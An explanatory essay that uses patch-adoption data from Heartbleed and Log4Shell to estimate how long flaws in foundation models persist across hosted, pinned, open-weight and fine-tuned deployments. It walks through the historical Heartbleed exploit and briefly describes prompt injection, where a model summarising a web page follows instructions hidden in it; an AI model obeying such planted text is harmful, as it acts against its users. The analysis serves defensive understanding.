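# Heartbleed, Log4Shell and slow software patching as precedents for flaws in AI models

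## Patch curves, remediation lag and the ways a model is deployed

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and that other companies build into many products, such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise medical notes. A flaw in the model, here meaning a known behaviour or weakness that its users would want removed, can therefore affect all of those products. How long do those products stay affected after the flaw becomes known?

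Software has long had the same kind of trouble, because programmers also build on shared components. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library, that let attackers read pieces of a server's memory. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) cites a figure of 1.4 million affected servers for comparison with its own data. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a bug in log4j-core, a Java logging library, that let attackers run code on a machine by getting a certain line of text into a program's log. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023), a study of the main public repository of Java libraries, reported that it took 308 days for half of the affected libraries to become clean.

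How far such cases apply to AI depends on what would count as fixing a model and who controls the copy that a product runs.

### Three delays

First, someone has to find the flaw. Then someone, usually the component's developer, has to produce a fix. In software the fix is a patch, a changed version of the component that removes the flaw and should leave the rest as it was. Finally, every user has to adopt the patch. A user's remediation lag is the time from the patch's release to that user's adoption of it. These intervals behave differently enough to need separate treatment. Lidestri and Rowe, in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, fitted separate models to the time from a flaw's creation to its disclosure and the time from disclosure to a patch.

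For software, producing the fix is usually quick. Nappa and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Adobe Reader and Word, across 8.4 million computers. For 77% of the flaws, patching began within a week before or after public disclosure. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), named for the public catalogue numbers of known flaws, gives a slower median of 34 days for creating a patch. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because Adobe and Microsoft time their security announcements to coincide with the patch. A fix released on the day of disclosure can therefore have taken weeks to make.

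A software fix tends to exist within weeks, and researchers have mostly measured how long users then take to install it. This limits the comparison with AI models. If a developer cannot remove a flaw from a model without disturbing everything else, the remediation lag never begins, and data on how fast people install patches will not help estimate how long the flaw lasts.

### The survival curve

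The standard way to describe adoption comes from medical statistics. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of initially affected systems that are still affected t days after disclosure. Nappa and colleagues write it as a probability: if T is the time for which a randomly chosen system stays vulnerable, and F(t) is the probability that T is at most t, then

S(t) = Pr[T > t] = 1 − F(t).

The curve S(t), the share of systems still unpatched at time t, starts at 1 and can only fall. The half-life is the time S(t) takes to reach 0.5, and the time to fix 90% of systems is the time it takes to reach 0.1. The long tail consists of the systems still unpatched after the early wave of patching has slowed.

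Estimating S(t) takes care because some systems drop out of view. If a computer's owner uninstalls the monitoring software halfway through a study, researchers can't tell whether the computer is later patched. Nappa and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts such a computer as vulnerable until it disappears and excludes it from then on. Treating every vanished computer as fixed would make the curve fall too fast.

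Gerhard Eschelbeck, then chief technology officer of the security company Qualys, found that the number of systems with a given critical flaw fell by half every 30 days (Fisher, *Black Hat*, 2003). Qualys' *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (2009) still put the average half-life at about 30 days, based on 104 million scans.

Measured patching times depend heavily on what researchers count and when they start timing. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, using Qualys data on flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers. CyberScoop, covering the Verizon report to which Qualys supplied that data, quotes a median of 43 days for a flaw to be fully patched, up from 32 the year before. Both figures are probably right, because Abbasi counts instances, meaning one flaw on one system, while a flaw is fully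 patched only when an organisation has fixed it on every machine. Abbasi's survival curve also starts when the government lists a flaw, and by then organisations had already closed 12.1% of the 2025 instances.

### Why the curve flattens

A half-life sums up the whole curve only if the rate of fixing stays constant. Suppose 1,000 systems have a flaw, and every week their owners fix 26% of those that remain. After one week 740 are left, after two weeks 548, and after n weeks 1,000 × 0.74ⁿ. Each halving takes the same time, about 2.3 weeks. If fixing goes on continuously at a rate β, the curve is exponential:

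S(t) = e^(−βt), with a half-life of ln 2 / β, or about 0.69 / β.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models patch deployment in this way. It sets β at 1/144 per day because about half of all flaws have half of their patches adopted within about 100 days.

The same 1,000 systems could instead be split into two equal groups. Fast owners fix half of their remaining 500 systems each week, while slow owners fix 2% of theirs. Neither group changes its pace. In the first week they fix 250 and 10 systems, or 26% of the total, so this population looks the same as the uniform one at first but diverges from it in later weeks.

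| Weeks after disclosure | Still affected, everyone at 26% a week | Still affected, half fast and half slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 740 | 740 |
| 2 | 548 | 605 |
| 4 | 300 | 492 |
| 8 | 90 | 427 |
| 26 | fewer than 1 | 296 |
| 52 | 0 | 175 |

The unpatched share of the mixed population falls to a half in the fourth week but doesn't reach a quarter until week 35. By the eighth week the overall rate of fixing has dropped from 26% to about 2.4%, because the fast owners have already patched, even though no individual owner has slowed down. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes this effect in people, animals and machines. The members at highest risk exit first, so the curve for the whole group can look quite unlike the curve for any part of it.

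Measured patch curves look much more like the right-hand column. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, which covers nearly 300 organisations, gives a median of 100 days to fix a flaw, the same half-life that *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* uses. At a constant rate, about 8% of flaws would still be open after a year, but Cyentia found 25%. In the data of Nappa and colleagues, Chrome patches reached half of vulnerable hosts in a median of 15 days. A constant rate would then reach 90% by day 50, but the median time to 90% was 246 days. Abbasi's curve for 2025 has 35% of instances open at day 28 and a long tail of 9%, or roughly 47 million instances with no fix in prospect. (Qualys sells tools for closing them, which is a reason for some caution about the framing, but less about the shape of the curve.) *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also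 found that the time flaws stay open follows a heavy-tailed distribution, which falls off far more slowly than an exponential. Eschelbeck, who estimated a half-life of 30 days, had already noted in 2003 that some flaws almost never die out.

Nappa and colleagues found direct evidence that different groups patch at different speeds. The median time to patch half of the hosts was 18 days for security analysts, 24 for software developers and 45 for users in general. A flattening patch curve alone does not prove that the population is mixed, because the curve could also flatten if everyone's diligence faded equally as the news got older.

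Some of the tail is also software that nobody runs. Earlier research found that 97% of active Chrome installations were up to date within 21 days of a release. Nappa and colleagues attribute the gap between those 21 days and their own 246 mainly to copies that sit on a disk and are rarely opened. This matters a lot for downloaded AI models, because a stored file creates a different kind of exposure from a model that answers customers.

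### Dependencies and pinning

Users cannot always choose how quickly they patch. In an invented example, the developers of an invoicing program list one component, a PDF library at version 3.1, which itself depends on a logging library at version 2.4. The PDF library is a direct dependency because the developers list it themselves. The logging library, which the program includes only through another component, is a transitive dependency, and the invoicing team may never have heard of it.

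Someone then finds a flaw in logging version 2.4, and its developers release a patched 2.5. The invoicing program keeps using 2.4 until the PDF library's developers test 2.5 and release a version 3.2 that lists it, and the invoicing team then moves from 3.1 to 3.2. The program therefore goes through two remediation lags, one after the other. The team could avoid waiting for 3.2 by listing logging 2.5 itself, because Maven, the Java system in the Log4Shell study, uses the version named closest to the program. But it would then be running the PDF library with a component that the library's developers had not tested.

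Both lists in the example name one exact version, a practice called version pinning, so newer versions are never picked up automatically. If the PDF library had specified "2.4 or any later 2.x", the next build of the program could have included the patch without anyone having to choose it. Developers pin because new versions sometimes break things, and Java developers almost always do it. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* found that 99.21% of version specifications named a single version, though Maven treats these as preferences and can override them when two components specify different versions. The same study found that the affected share fell faster among libraries that depended on log4j-core directly than among those that depended on it indirectly.

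One machine can also hold several copies of the same flawed code. Adobe Reader and Adobe Air each came with its own Flash library, so a user who had updated the Flash plugin could still have two vulnerable versions. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two applications shared. The patches for the two applications came out a median of 11 days apart, and up to 118.

A product's developers may call an AI model directly, or they may buy a transcription or search service that calls it for them. In the second case, someone else chooses the model version.

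### Four ways of deploying a model

Most commercial products call a model over the internet, and the model runs on the provider's machines. Each request from the customer's program names either a snapshot, which is a dated, fixed version of the model, or an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version.

When a customer uses an alias, the provider decides which version of the model runs. Google Cloud's *model versions* page describes auto-updated aliases that move to each new stable version without any action by the customer, and a 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that the company typically moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot. This is about as close as AI comes to Chrome's automatic updates, but an alias can be limited to one line of models. Google's alias for Gemini 2.0 Flash still pointed to a 2.0 version when 2.5 Flash was available, and Anthropic's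 older aliases pointed to the latest snapshot of one minor version. Such an alias delivers a fix only if the provider releases it within that line, not just in the next generation of models.

A customer who names a snapshot has pinned the model, and providers have encouraged this. The same Anthropic page recommended exact versions for products in live use because they keep behaviour consistent. Anthropic also states that it does not change the weights (a model's trained numbers) or configuration behind an existing model name, and that since its 4.6 generation even names without a date are fixed snapshots. Anyone who counts model names in source code without knowing this will mistake some pinned models for aliases.

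So the customer decides when to leave a snapshot, but only until the provider shuts it down and it stops answering requests. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. A snapshot of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, some 29 months later. For a customer who does nothing, a flaw in that snapshot ends on that date, whereas most software flaws have no such firm end date. However, OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for use after the shutdown.

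An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download and run. Only the person running a self-hosted copy can change it. The original developer can publish a better version and urge people to adopt it, but cannot replace the old file or set a shutdown date that forces them to switch. The nearest case in the data of Nappa and colleagues is Wireshark, a network analysis tool whose users had to install every update by hand. By the end of 2012, no group of Wireshark flaws, including those from 2008, had been patched on half of the vulnerable hosts. The sample had only about a thousand vulnerable Wireshark hosts, against about a million for Word, so the case is better evidence of what can happen without automatic updates than of what usually happens.

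A derivative model is made from another model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), merging it with other models or compressing it so that it takes less computing power to run. If the derivative is released as an open file, the original's developer can fix only the original. The derivative's maker then has to repeat the work on the fixed version, and everyone who runs the derivative has to switch to the new one. The invoicing program had to wait in a similar way for the developers of its PDF library, but they could in principle just change a version number and run their tests. The maker of a derivative can't do this, because the original's weights are mixed into the derivative's own.

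When a customer fine-tunes a model on a provider's machines, the provider decides how long the fine-tuned model runs. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs, although their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model. A customer who learns of a flaw in the base model after that date can keep using the flawed fine-tuned model until the shutdown or give it up, but cannot rebuild it on a newer model through the same service.

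## Internet-wide scans: how fast servers were patched against Heartbleed

The Heartbleed patch was small and came out on the day the flaw became public, and the news was hard to miss. Researchers could also test any public server without its owner's help. The speed of patching was therefore close to a best case for software, but some servers still went unpatched for a long time.

### A missing length check

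Websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS (HTTPS is web traffic sent over TLS), and many servers use the OpenSSL library to implement it. TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, for checking that the other side is still connected. One side sends a short text and the other sends it back.

A heartbeat request consists of a one-byte type, a two-byte number for the length of the text, the text itself and at least 16 bytes of random padding. OpenSSL used the stated length without comparing it with the text that had actually arrived. An attack went like this:

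1. The attacker sends a text of one byte but gives its length as 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes.
2. OpenSSL sets aside about 64 KB for the reply and copies that much into it, starting from the one-byte text.
3. The real text ends after the first byte, so the rest of the copy is whatever happened to lie next to it in the server's memory.
4. The server sends all of it to the attacker.

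According to Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues' *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), the attacker couldn't choose which part of memory the server returned but could repeat the request indefinitely, and OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeats. The memory could hold passwords, users' data or the server's private key, the secret that lets a site prove its identity. The patch adds one check that makes OpenSSL discard any request whose stated length exceeds the text it contains.

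Most websites had no use for heartbeats, but administrators could turn them off only by rebuilding OpenSSL with a special option. That was probably more work than installing the patch.

### Seventeen days of private notice

The flawed code reached users in OpenSSL 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012, and nobody reported it for two years. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) gives a timeline of the discovery and early patching. Neel Mehta of Google found the bug on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other sites, heard about the bug privately and patched on 31 March. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. On 2 April the Finnish company Codenomicon found the bug independently, and then reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, patched on 4 April.

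Once the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the bug, it decided to release a fix. Version 1.0.1g came out at 17:49 UTC on 7 April, and a security advisory followed about three hours later. Red Hat, Debian and a few other operating system distributors had less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Durumeric and colleagues think that this hasty disclosure slowed patching.

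Like Google with Heartbleed, a company that hosts its own AI model can change what runs on its machines before it tells anyone about a flaw. Server owners who got no private warning of Heartbleed had to wait until the bug was made public on 7 April.

### The patch curve

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning on 9 April, 48 hours after disclosure. They repeatedly tested the Alexa top million, a list of the most visited websites, and 1% random samples of all public IPv4 addresses, the older and more common kind of internet address. Their scanner sent a heartbeat request with a stated length of zero and no text or padding. A patched server ignores such a request, but a vulnerable one replies with some padding. One harmless request could therefore show whether a server was vulnerable, whereas a single test of an AI model may miss a flaw that appears in only some of its answers.

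The scanner had a bug that recorded a server as safe if the test timed out. To find out how often this happened, the researchers compared full scans of the internet from 24 April and 1 May. In the first scan, 6.5% of hosts were marked safe but were found to be vulnerable a week later. These were probably errors, since people rarely unpatch a server. In the second scan, 24% of hosts failed a later step of the test and so might have timed out. Of those, 44% had been marked safe, so at most 10.5% of all labels were wrong. The errors were spread evenly across addresses. They make every point on the curve somewhat too low but shouldn't change its shape much.

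Nobody had counted vulnerable sites before the disclosure, and many of the most popular ones patched within hours, so Durumeric and colleagues had to estimate upper and lower bounds for the share that was vulnerable at first. On 9 April, 60% of HTTPS sites in the top million supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected, such as Apache or Nginx. The upper bound is therefore about 55% of HTTPS sites, which assumes that all of these had started with a flawed OpenSSL. The lower bound uses support for newer versions of TLS as a sign of the flawed software, because OpenSSL 1.0.1 introduced two of them along with the flaw. In older survey data on 171,608 sites, 32.6% supported one of those versions, and 72.7% of that group ran affected server software. That makes about 24% of all the sites surveyed.

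The table below shows later readings divided by each of these starting points. The 16 April reading comes from the same team's running report, Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014).

| Date (2014) | HTTPS sites in the top million still vulnerable | Share of initially vulnerable sites left, if 55% at first | Share left, if 24% at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 24–55% | 100% | 100% |
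| 9 April | 11.5% | 21% | 48% |
| 16 April | 5.2% | 9% | 22% |
| 4 June | 3.1% | 6% | 13% |

After two months, about 6 to 13% of the sites that had been vulnerable still were. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how many sites were vulnerable at the start. If the scanner missed 6.5 to 10.5% of vulnerable sites, the June figure should be 3.3 to 3.5%, which widens the range only slightly, to about 6 to 14%.

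Zhang and colleagues reached a similar estimate by a different method. At the end of April they looked for servers that had ever been vulnerable, including those since patched. They checked which servers supported heartbeats, and used a second feature to exclude the one other common TLS library that might also support heartbeats. The method recognised 98.1% of the 8,651 hosts that a scan on 9 April had found vulnerable. It misses servers whose owners removed heartbeat support, and wrongly includes servers upgraded from a very old OpenSSL directly to the patched version. Of 122,832 certificates (the files that identify a site) on once-vulnerable servers, 11,915, or about 10%, were on servers still vulnerable on 30 April. This share is within the other study's range and doesn't depend on guessing how many sites were vulnerable on 7 April.

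The half-life was under two days from either starting point, compared with the 100 days Cyentia found for flaws in general. But patching slowed sharply after two weeks, and the share of vulnerable sites fell only slightly between 26 April and 4 June. If owners had kept up even the slower of the two possible early rates, fewer than 1% of the affected sites would have remained vulnerable after two weeks.

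Much of the fast early patching took place on the most popular sites. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but a scan that M. Al-Bassam finished 22 hours after disclosure found only five of them still vulnerable. Of the 4,317 sites in the top 10,000 that supported HTTPS, the scan found 630 vulnerable, or about 15%, including Yahoo. When Durumeric and colleagues began scanning, the highest-ranked site still vulnerable was number 689.

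Across the whole internet, the vulnerable share of HTTPS hosts fell from 6.0% on 9 April to 1.9% on 4 June. Much of that drop, from 4.6% to 2.6%, happened between 22 and 23 April, when a handful of hosting companies patched large numbers of machines at once. On 9 April, ten networks held 57% of all vulnerable hosts but only 8.6% of HTTPS hosts. An average over millions of servers can therefore depend on decisions at a few companies. Aliases for hosted AI models concentrate control over updates even further.

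Heartbleed was also patched unusually quickly at first. In Fortune (2015), a security specialist named Heidt called its patch rate "exceptionally good" and pointed out that a machine without Heartbleed could easily have dozens of other unpatched flaws. Site owners also fixed it somewhat faster than they had replaced weak encryption keys from Debian in 2008. A burst of patching followed by a slowdown is more common. After two serious flaws in the programming language PHP were disclosed in October 2026, upgrades surged for two days and then fell sharply, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

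### How soon attacks began

Durumeric and colleagues searched recordings of network traffic from two research institutes and from a decoy server in Amazon's cloud. The first attempt to exploit Heartbleed that they found came at 15:18 UTC on 8 April, 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure, from a machine at the University of Latvia. Censys reports that the Michigan team's own decoys were first probed 21 minutes later. Most of the top 100 sites had patched by then, but everyone else still had at least half of the eventual two-month patching period ahead, as well as all of the long tail of slower patching.

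By the end of April, the recordings contained 5,948 attempts to exploit Heartbleed, from 692 machines. Most of these attempts, 3,964, came from one public website where people could check whether a server was vulnerable. Seven attackers got data out of 12 machines, not counting the decoy.

To check whether anyone had used the bug before it became public, the researchers searched traffic from before 7 April, including about two months each from early 2012 and early 2013, and found no attempts. This makes a broad sweep of the internet unlikely during those periods, but it is weak evidence against an attack by someone careful who already knew which server to target. Such an attack would have left nothing in the server's own logs. SecurityWeek reported that some researchers later came to believe hackers had used Heartbleed to steal 4.5 million healthcare records.

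### The certificates that owners left in place

Patching a server stops further leaks, but an attacker who has already copied its private key can still use the key to pretend to be the site. After patching, owners of vulnerable servers therefore also had to get a new certificate with a new key and have the old certificate revoked, meaning that the company that issued it adds it to a public list of certificates that browsers should reject.

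Most owners who patched their servers did not replace their certificates. Durumeric and colleagues found that within a month, owners had patched 73% of the hosts that were vulnerable on 9 April but had replaced the certificates of only 10.1% of the vulnerable sites in the top million. Of the owners who replaced certificates, 14% reused the old private key, which made the replacement pointless, and only 19% revoked the old certificate. So at most about 2% of these sites were patched, got a certificate with a new key and had the old one revoked.

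These were the slower owners, because anyone who acted in the first 48 hours had already left the group. Zhang and colleagues included the faster owners and found somewhat better results. They tracked certificates through roughly weekly scans from October 2013 to the end of April 2014. Of 107,712 certificates whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed, owners had replaced 26.7% by 30 April. Among the replacements they attributed to Heartbleed, 4.1% kept the old key. After three weeks, more than 87% of the exposed certificates had not been revoked.

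Zhang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the revocations. With x as the number of days since disclosure, the share of exposed certificates not yet revoked was roughly

0.179e^(−0.073x) + 0.830.

The first term halves about every nine and a half days, much like the exponential curve in the previous section, but the second term never shrinks. Taken literally, the formula implies that 83% of owners would never revoke their certificates, so the curve never falls to half and has no half-life. Three weeks of data aren't enough to establish that those owners would never do so, but some of the certificates would have stayed valid until 2020 unless somebody revoked them.

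People seem to have caused the delay. Revocations dipped every weekend, even in April 2014, although 95% of the issuing companies had updated their revocation lists within the previous day. Patching was routine work for administrators, but getting a new certificate meant dealing with another company. The danger was also less clear, because owners could not tell whether anyone had taken their key.

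Replacing a flawed AI model could leave a similar second job. A company that drops a coding model because it writes insecure code still has the code the model wrote. Records of which model the company now calls would show a completed fix while that insecure code kept running.

### Counting what was left

The counts for later years come from other people with other tools. Robert Graham of the security company Errata Security scanned the internet soon after disclosure, a month later and again in June. The company published the first two results in *600,000 servers vulnerable to heartbleed* (2014) and *300k servers vulnerable to Heartbleed one month later* (2014), and SecurityWeek reported the June result. SecurityWeek also reported the figures from 2015 to 2017, which come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The last count, in Kopriva's *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other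 vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (2020), is also from Shodan.

| When | Systems still vulnerable | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2014 | 615,268 | Errata Security |
| 8 May 2014 | 318,239 | Errata Security |
| June 2014 | 309,197 | Errata Security |
| November 2015 | 238,000 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | 199,594 | Shodan |
| November 2020 | 204,878 | Shodan |

Errata's first two counts suggest that owners fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems in a month. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because the April scan reached 28.6 million machines that supported TLS and the May scan reached only 22 million. Graham suspected that networks had noticed his earlier probes and started blocking him. The vulnerable share of the machines reached fell from about 2.2% to 1.4%, a drop of about a third. The number of vulnerable machines hardly changed from May to June.

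The initial number of vulnerable servers is as uncertain as the initial number of vulnerable websites. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 2.0 million HTTPS hosts were vulnerable on 9 April, more than three times Errata's figure of 615,268 for about the same time. Their scanner could miss vulnerable servers but could not flag safe ones by mistake, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Kopriva's 2020 count would be a tenth of the original total using the higher figure, or a third using Errata's.

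None of these figures is strictly a count of servers. Graham pointed out that millions of addresses can lead to a single machine that distributes traffic, and one address can also host many websites. CERT.at's *Heartbleed* (2017) describes daily scans that start from Austrian domain names instead of addresses, and the two approaches can give very different results. Scans from outside also miss anything behind a firewall. Errata tested only the standard port for secure web traffic, which leaves out mail servers. Durumeric and colleagues found that 7.5% of the mail servers that offered TLS were vulnerable on 10 April. Phones running Android 4.1.1 also had the flaw, which let malicious websites read their memory, but no scan of public servers would find them.

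The hosts that stayed vulnerable longest were mostly devices that few people think of as servers. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. By 24 April such devices made up 56% of the hosts still vulnerable, and many of their owners probably had no way to install a fix at the time. Graham scanned again after six months and told Vice that most of the remaining cases were connected devices rather than web servers.

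The remaining vulnerable servers were patched extremely slowly. Of the servers that were vulnerable on 24 April and that the researchers successfully retested a week later, only 0.36% were no longer vulnerable. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years to fix half of them. The comparison covers only servers that kept the same certificate, so it leaves out those whose owners patched them and replaced the certificate in the same week. The certificate figures suggest that few owners did both.

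The latest credible count is from November 2020, six and a half years after the patch. Kopriva warned that Shodan's results can be outdated or wrong, but he checked a small subset of its detections for various flaws by hand, and most were correct. His figure for Heartbleed is slightly higher than Shodan's from January 2017. Perhaps almost nobody fixed or retired a vulnerable machine in those four years, or perhaps people did while others connected old devices or installed old software at about the same pace. The totals are consistent with either explanation, but the second would mean that systems were still becoming vulnerable years after the patch came out.

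## Dependency graphs and download counts: how long Log4Shell has lasted

A single harmless request could show whether a server had Heartbleed. Log4Shell was much harder to find, because the flawed library was usually deep inside other programs. Researchers have had to track it indirectly, through published lists of components, download records and scans of private code. Their figures for the share still vulnerable more than a year after the fix range from under 3% to about 40%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

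### Text that ran as code

Many Java programs use Log4j to write their logs, which are running records of events such as logins and errors. In July 2013, the volunteers who maintain Log4j accepted an outside contributor's feature that made Log4j replace certain expressions in log text with the results of a lookup. The lookup could use JNDI, a standard Java service that finds objects by name, including objects on other machines.

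Much of what a program logs comes from strangers, such as the web address a visitor requests or the name of an uploaded file. An attacker could put code on a server and send text to a program with a lookup expression pointing to that server. When the program logged the text, Log4j contacted the server, fetched the code and ran it. The attacker needed no password, and analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

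Language models have a similar weakness, called prompt injection. A model that summarises a web page may follow instructions hidden in it. Log4j's maintainers could fix their library by restricting lookups, a feature that one of them said they all disliked and had kept only to support older programs. A model's developer has no such feature to restrict, because the model's main purpose is to follow instructions in text.

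The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives a timeline of the flaw's disclosure. It was the first investigation by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Log4j's maintainers work in public, so anyone could see their proposed fix from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on WeChat. The Board thought someone might have worked out the flaw from a test release of the fix, but couldn't confirm this. The maintainers then released version 2.15.0 early, on 10 December. Within five days of the disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

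Researchers then looked more closely at Log4j and soon found more flaws. Version 2.16.0 fixed another flaw that let attackers run their own code, 2.17.0 fixed one that let them crash programs, and 2.17.1, released on 28 December, fixed one more that let them run code. Anyone who had installed the first patch promptly had up to three more to install in under three weeks. The series of patches also complicates the statistics, because some researchers count a program as fixed from version 2.15.0, others from 2.16.0 or 2.17.0.

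### Inside other software

Nobody had a list of Log4j's users, because open-source projects don't usually track who installs their software. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies had to search their own systems to learn where they used Log4j. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly 16 years of work for one person. Some organisations keep software bills of materials, which list the components in each program, but none that the Board consulted had used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j.

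Hosted AI models differ here because their provider has an account for every direct customer and can write to all of them on the same day, though it generally can't reach the people who use its customers' products. The developer of an open-weight model is in a position much closer to that of Log4j's maintainers.

On 16 December 2021, Google (2021) counted 35,863 packages on Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries, with at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code. They made up more than 8% of the repository, whereas the average security notice for Maven Central affects 2% and the median one less than 0.1%. Only about 7,000 of the packages depended on Log4j directly. In more than 80% of the 35,863 packages, the affected code was more than one level down the chain of dependencies, commonly five levels and sometimes as many as nine.

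Google soon had to halve its total because a clarification limited the flaw to one part of Log4j, log4j-core. The official notice had also listed a second part, log4j-api. On 19 December the count for log4j-core alone was just over 17,000 packages, about 4% of the repository. The breakdown by depth covers the original, larger group of packages.

Each library in such a chain has to wait for the one above it, as the invoicing program waited for its PDF library. With five levels and 30 days at each, the last release would come after 150 days, even if nobody was especially slow. The developers of the final program can override its version of Log4j, but Maven doesn't pass the override on, so anyone who builds on that program has to repeat it.

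### The 308-day half-life

The half-life of 308 days comes from *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, which mapped all of Maven Central as of 1 April 2023. The map contains 541,753 libraries, nearly 11.9 million versions of them and about 83 million dependency links between those versions.

Maven works forwards from a program to its components, but the researchers wrote an algorithm that works backwards from the vulnerable versions of log4j-core. It finds every software version that depends on them, then every version that depends on those, and so on for ten levels. It ignores dependencies that Maven would not pass on, such as those a developer has explicitly excluded. Because a program may receive two different versions of log4j-core by separate routes, the algorithm then checks each result by working forwards to see which version Maven would select.

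The researchers tested 1,000 of the results with Maven's own tool, and 12 were wrong. This shows that the algorithm rarely marks a safe version as affected, but it doesn't show how many affected versions the algorithm misses.

In this study, a library is affected if its latest version depends on a vulnerable log4j-core. The affected share fell to 65% in the first three months and reached 50% in October 2022. At the early pace, it would have reached 50% after about five months instead of ten. By Google's corrected count, 25% of affected packages had a fixed version available by 19 December, ten days after disclosure. The two counts don't cover exactly the same packages, but together they suggest that most of the progress in those first three months came in the first fortnight.

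The share of affected programs fell more slowly where the dependency was deeper. The researchers suggest that developers further down the chain were less likely to know about the flaw. Their programs were also less likely to run the vulnerable code, so some of this delay may have done little harm.

The study found that developers also kept publishing versions that contained the flaw, with 11,822 released between the disclosure and April 2023. Only 668 belonged to libraries that depended on log4j-core directly, and the other 94% had inherited the flaw from another library. With Heartbleed, nobody could tell whether old servers were staying vulnerable or new vulnerable ones were replacing them. In the Maven data, affected releases were still coming out 15 months after the fix, though many were probably further releases of libraries that already had the flaw.

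Judging a library by its latest version can understate or overstate how many users are exposed. A library counts as patched once its maintainers publish a safe version, even if all of its users are still running the old one. An abandoned library counts as affected forever, even if nobody uses it. The study also didn't check whether a library ever calls the vulnerable part of log4j-core. Some programs could contain that code where attackers can't reach it.

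To study finished programs, the researchers also examined 9,220 Java projects on GitHub, each with at least 20 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 973 used log4j-core, and 392 of those (40%) still had a vulnerable version after 15 months. Many of these projects may no longer have had an active maintainer. When the researchers later tried to compile and test 374 vulnerable projects from the same collection, only 252 worked.

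### Where the fix got stuck

A patch for log4j-core was available from 10 December 2021, so later delays came from the people who had to pass it on. The Maven researchers traced how flaws in general, not just Log4Shell, spread from one library to the next. Where a fix was blocked, they looked for the first library that had failed to pass it on. Sometimes its maintainers had published new releases that still listed the vulnerable version. In other cases they had not published a release with the fix.

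Libraries that depended directly on the flawed component blocked 35.24% of the paths (about 165,000), nearly as many as libraries at the second to fifteenth levels combined, which blocked 36.72% (about 172,000). The maintainers of direct dependents therefore have unusual influence over how far a fix spreads. The method somewhat exaggerates their influence, because it assigns each path to the first library that blocked it, and a deeper library might have blocked the same path anyway.

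The researchers attribute these blockages mostly to pinning, which is nearly universal in Maven. Google gave the same explanation in 2021 and contrasted Maven with npm, the main JavaScript repository, where developers often allow a range of versions.

### Two studies of quick responses

*Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula, 2024), a study of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), makes developers look much faster. In 53 Maven projects, the median time from disclosure to a pull request about Log4j was 4.9 days. Developers usually accepted the change within another day, so the whole process took about six days. The changes were small and typically touched a single file, but developers took longer to accept them than other pull requests.

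These were the projects that reacted, but most of the 227 GitHub projects that Maeprasart and colleagues started with, all of which depended on log4j-core, had no pull request or discussion about Log4j in the period covered. The period ended on 27 December 2021, so a project that fixed the flaw in January could not be counted as a slow one. Even after a project accepts a fix, the libraries that depend on it don't get the fix until the project publishes a release.

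*Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period. It measured how long Maven packages that directly depended on log4j-core took to move to version 2.17.0 or later. Of these packages, 72.67% had moved within three months and 95.07% within a year. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that Log4Shell was nearly gone by the end of 2022.

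But the calculation included a package only if a release with an older log4j-core was followed by one with 2.17.0 or later. The researchers began with 10,650 packages and found 2,210 such updates. Some of the other packages had probably never used a vulnerable version, and others had never updated. The 95% therefore describes how quickly packages updated, among those that did. It also leaves out packages that received log4j-core indirectly, where the Maven study found the slowest progress.

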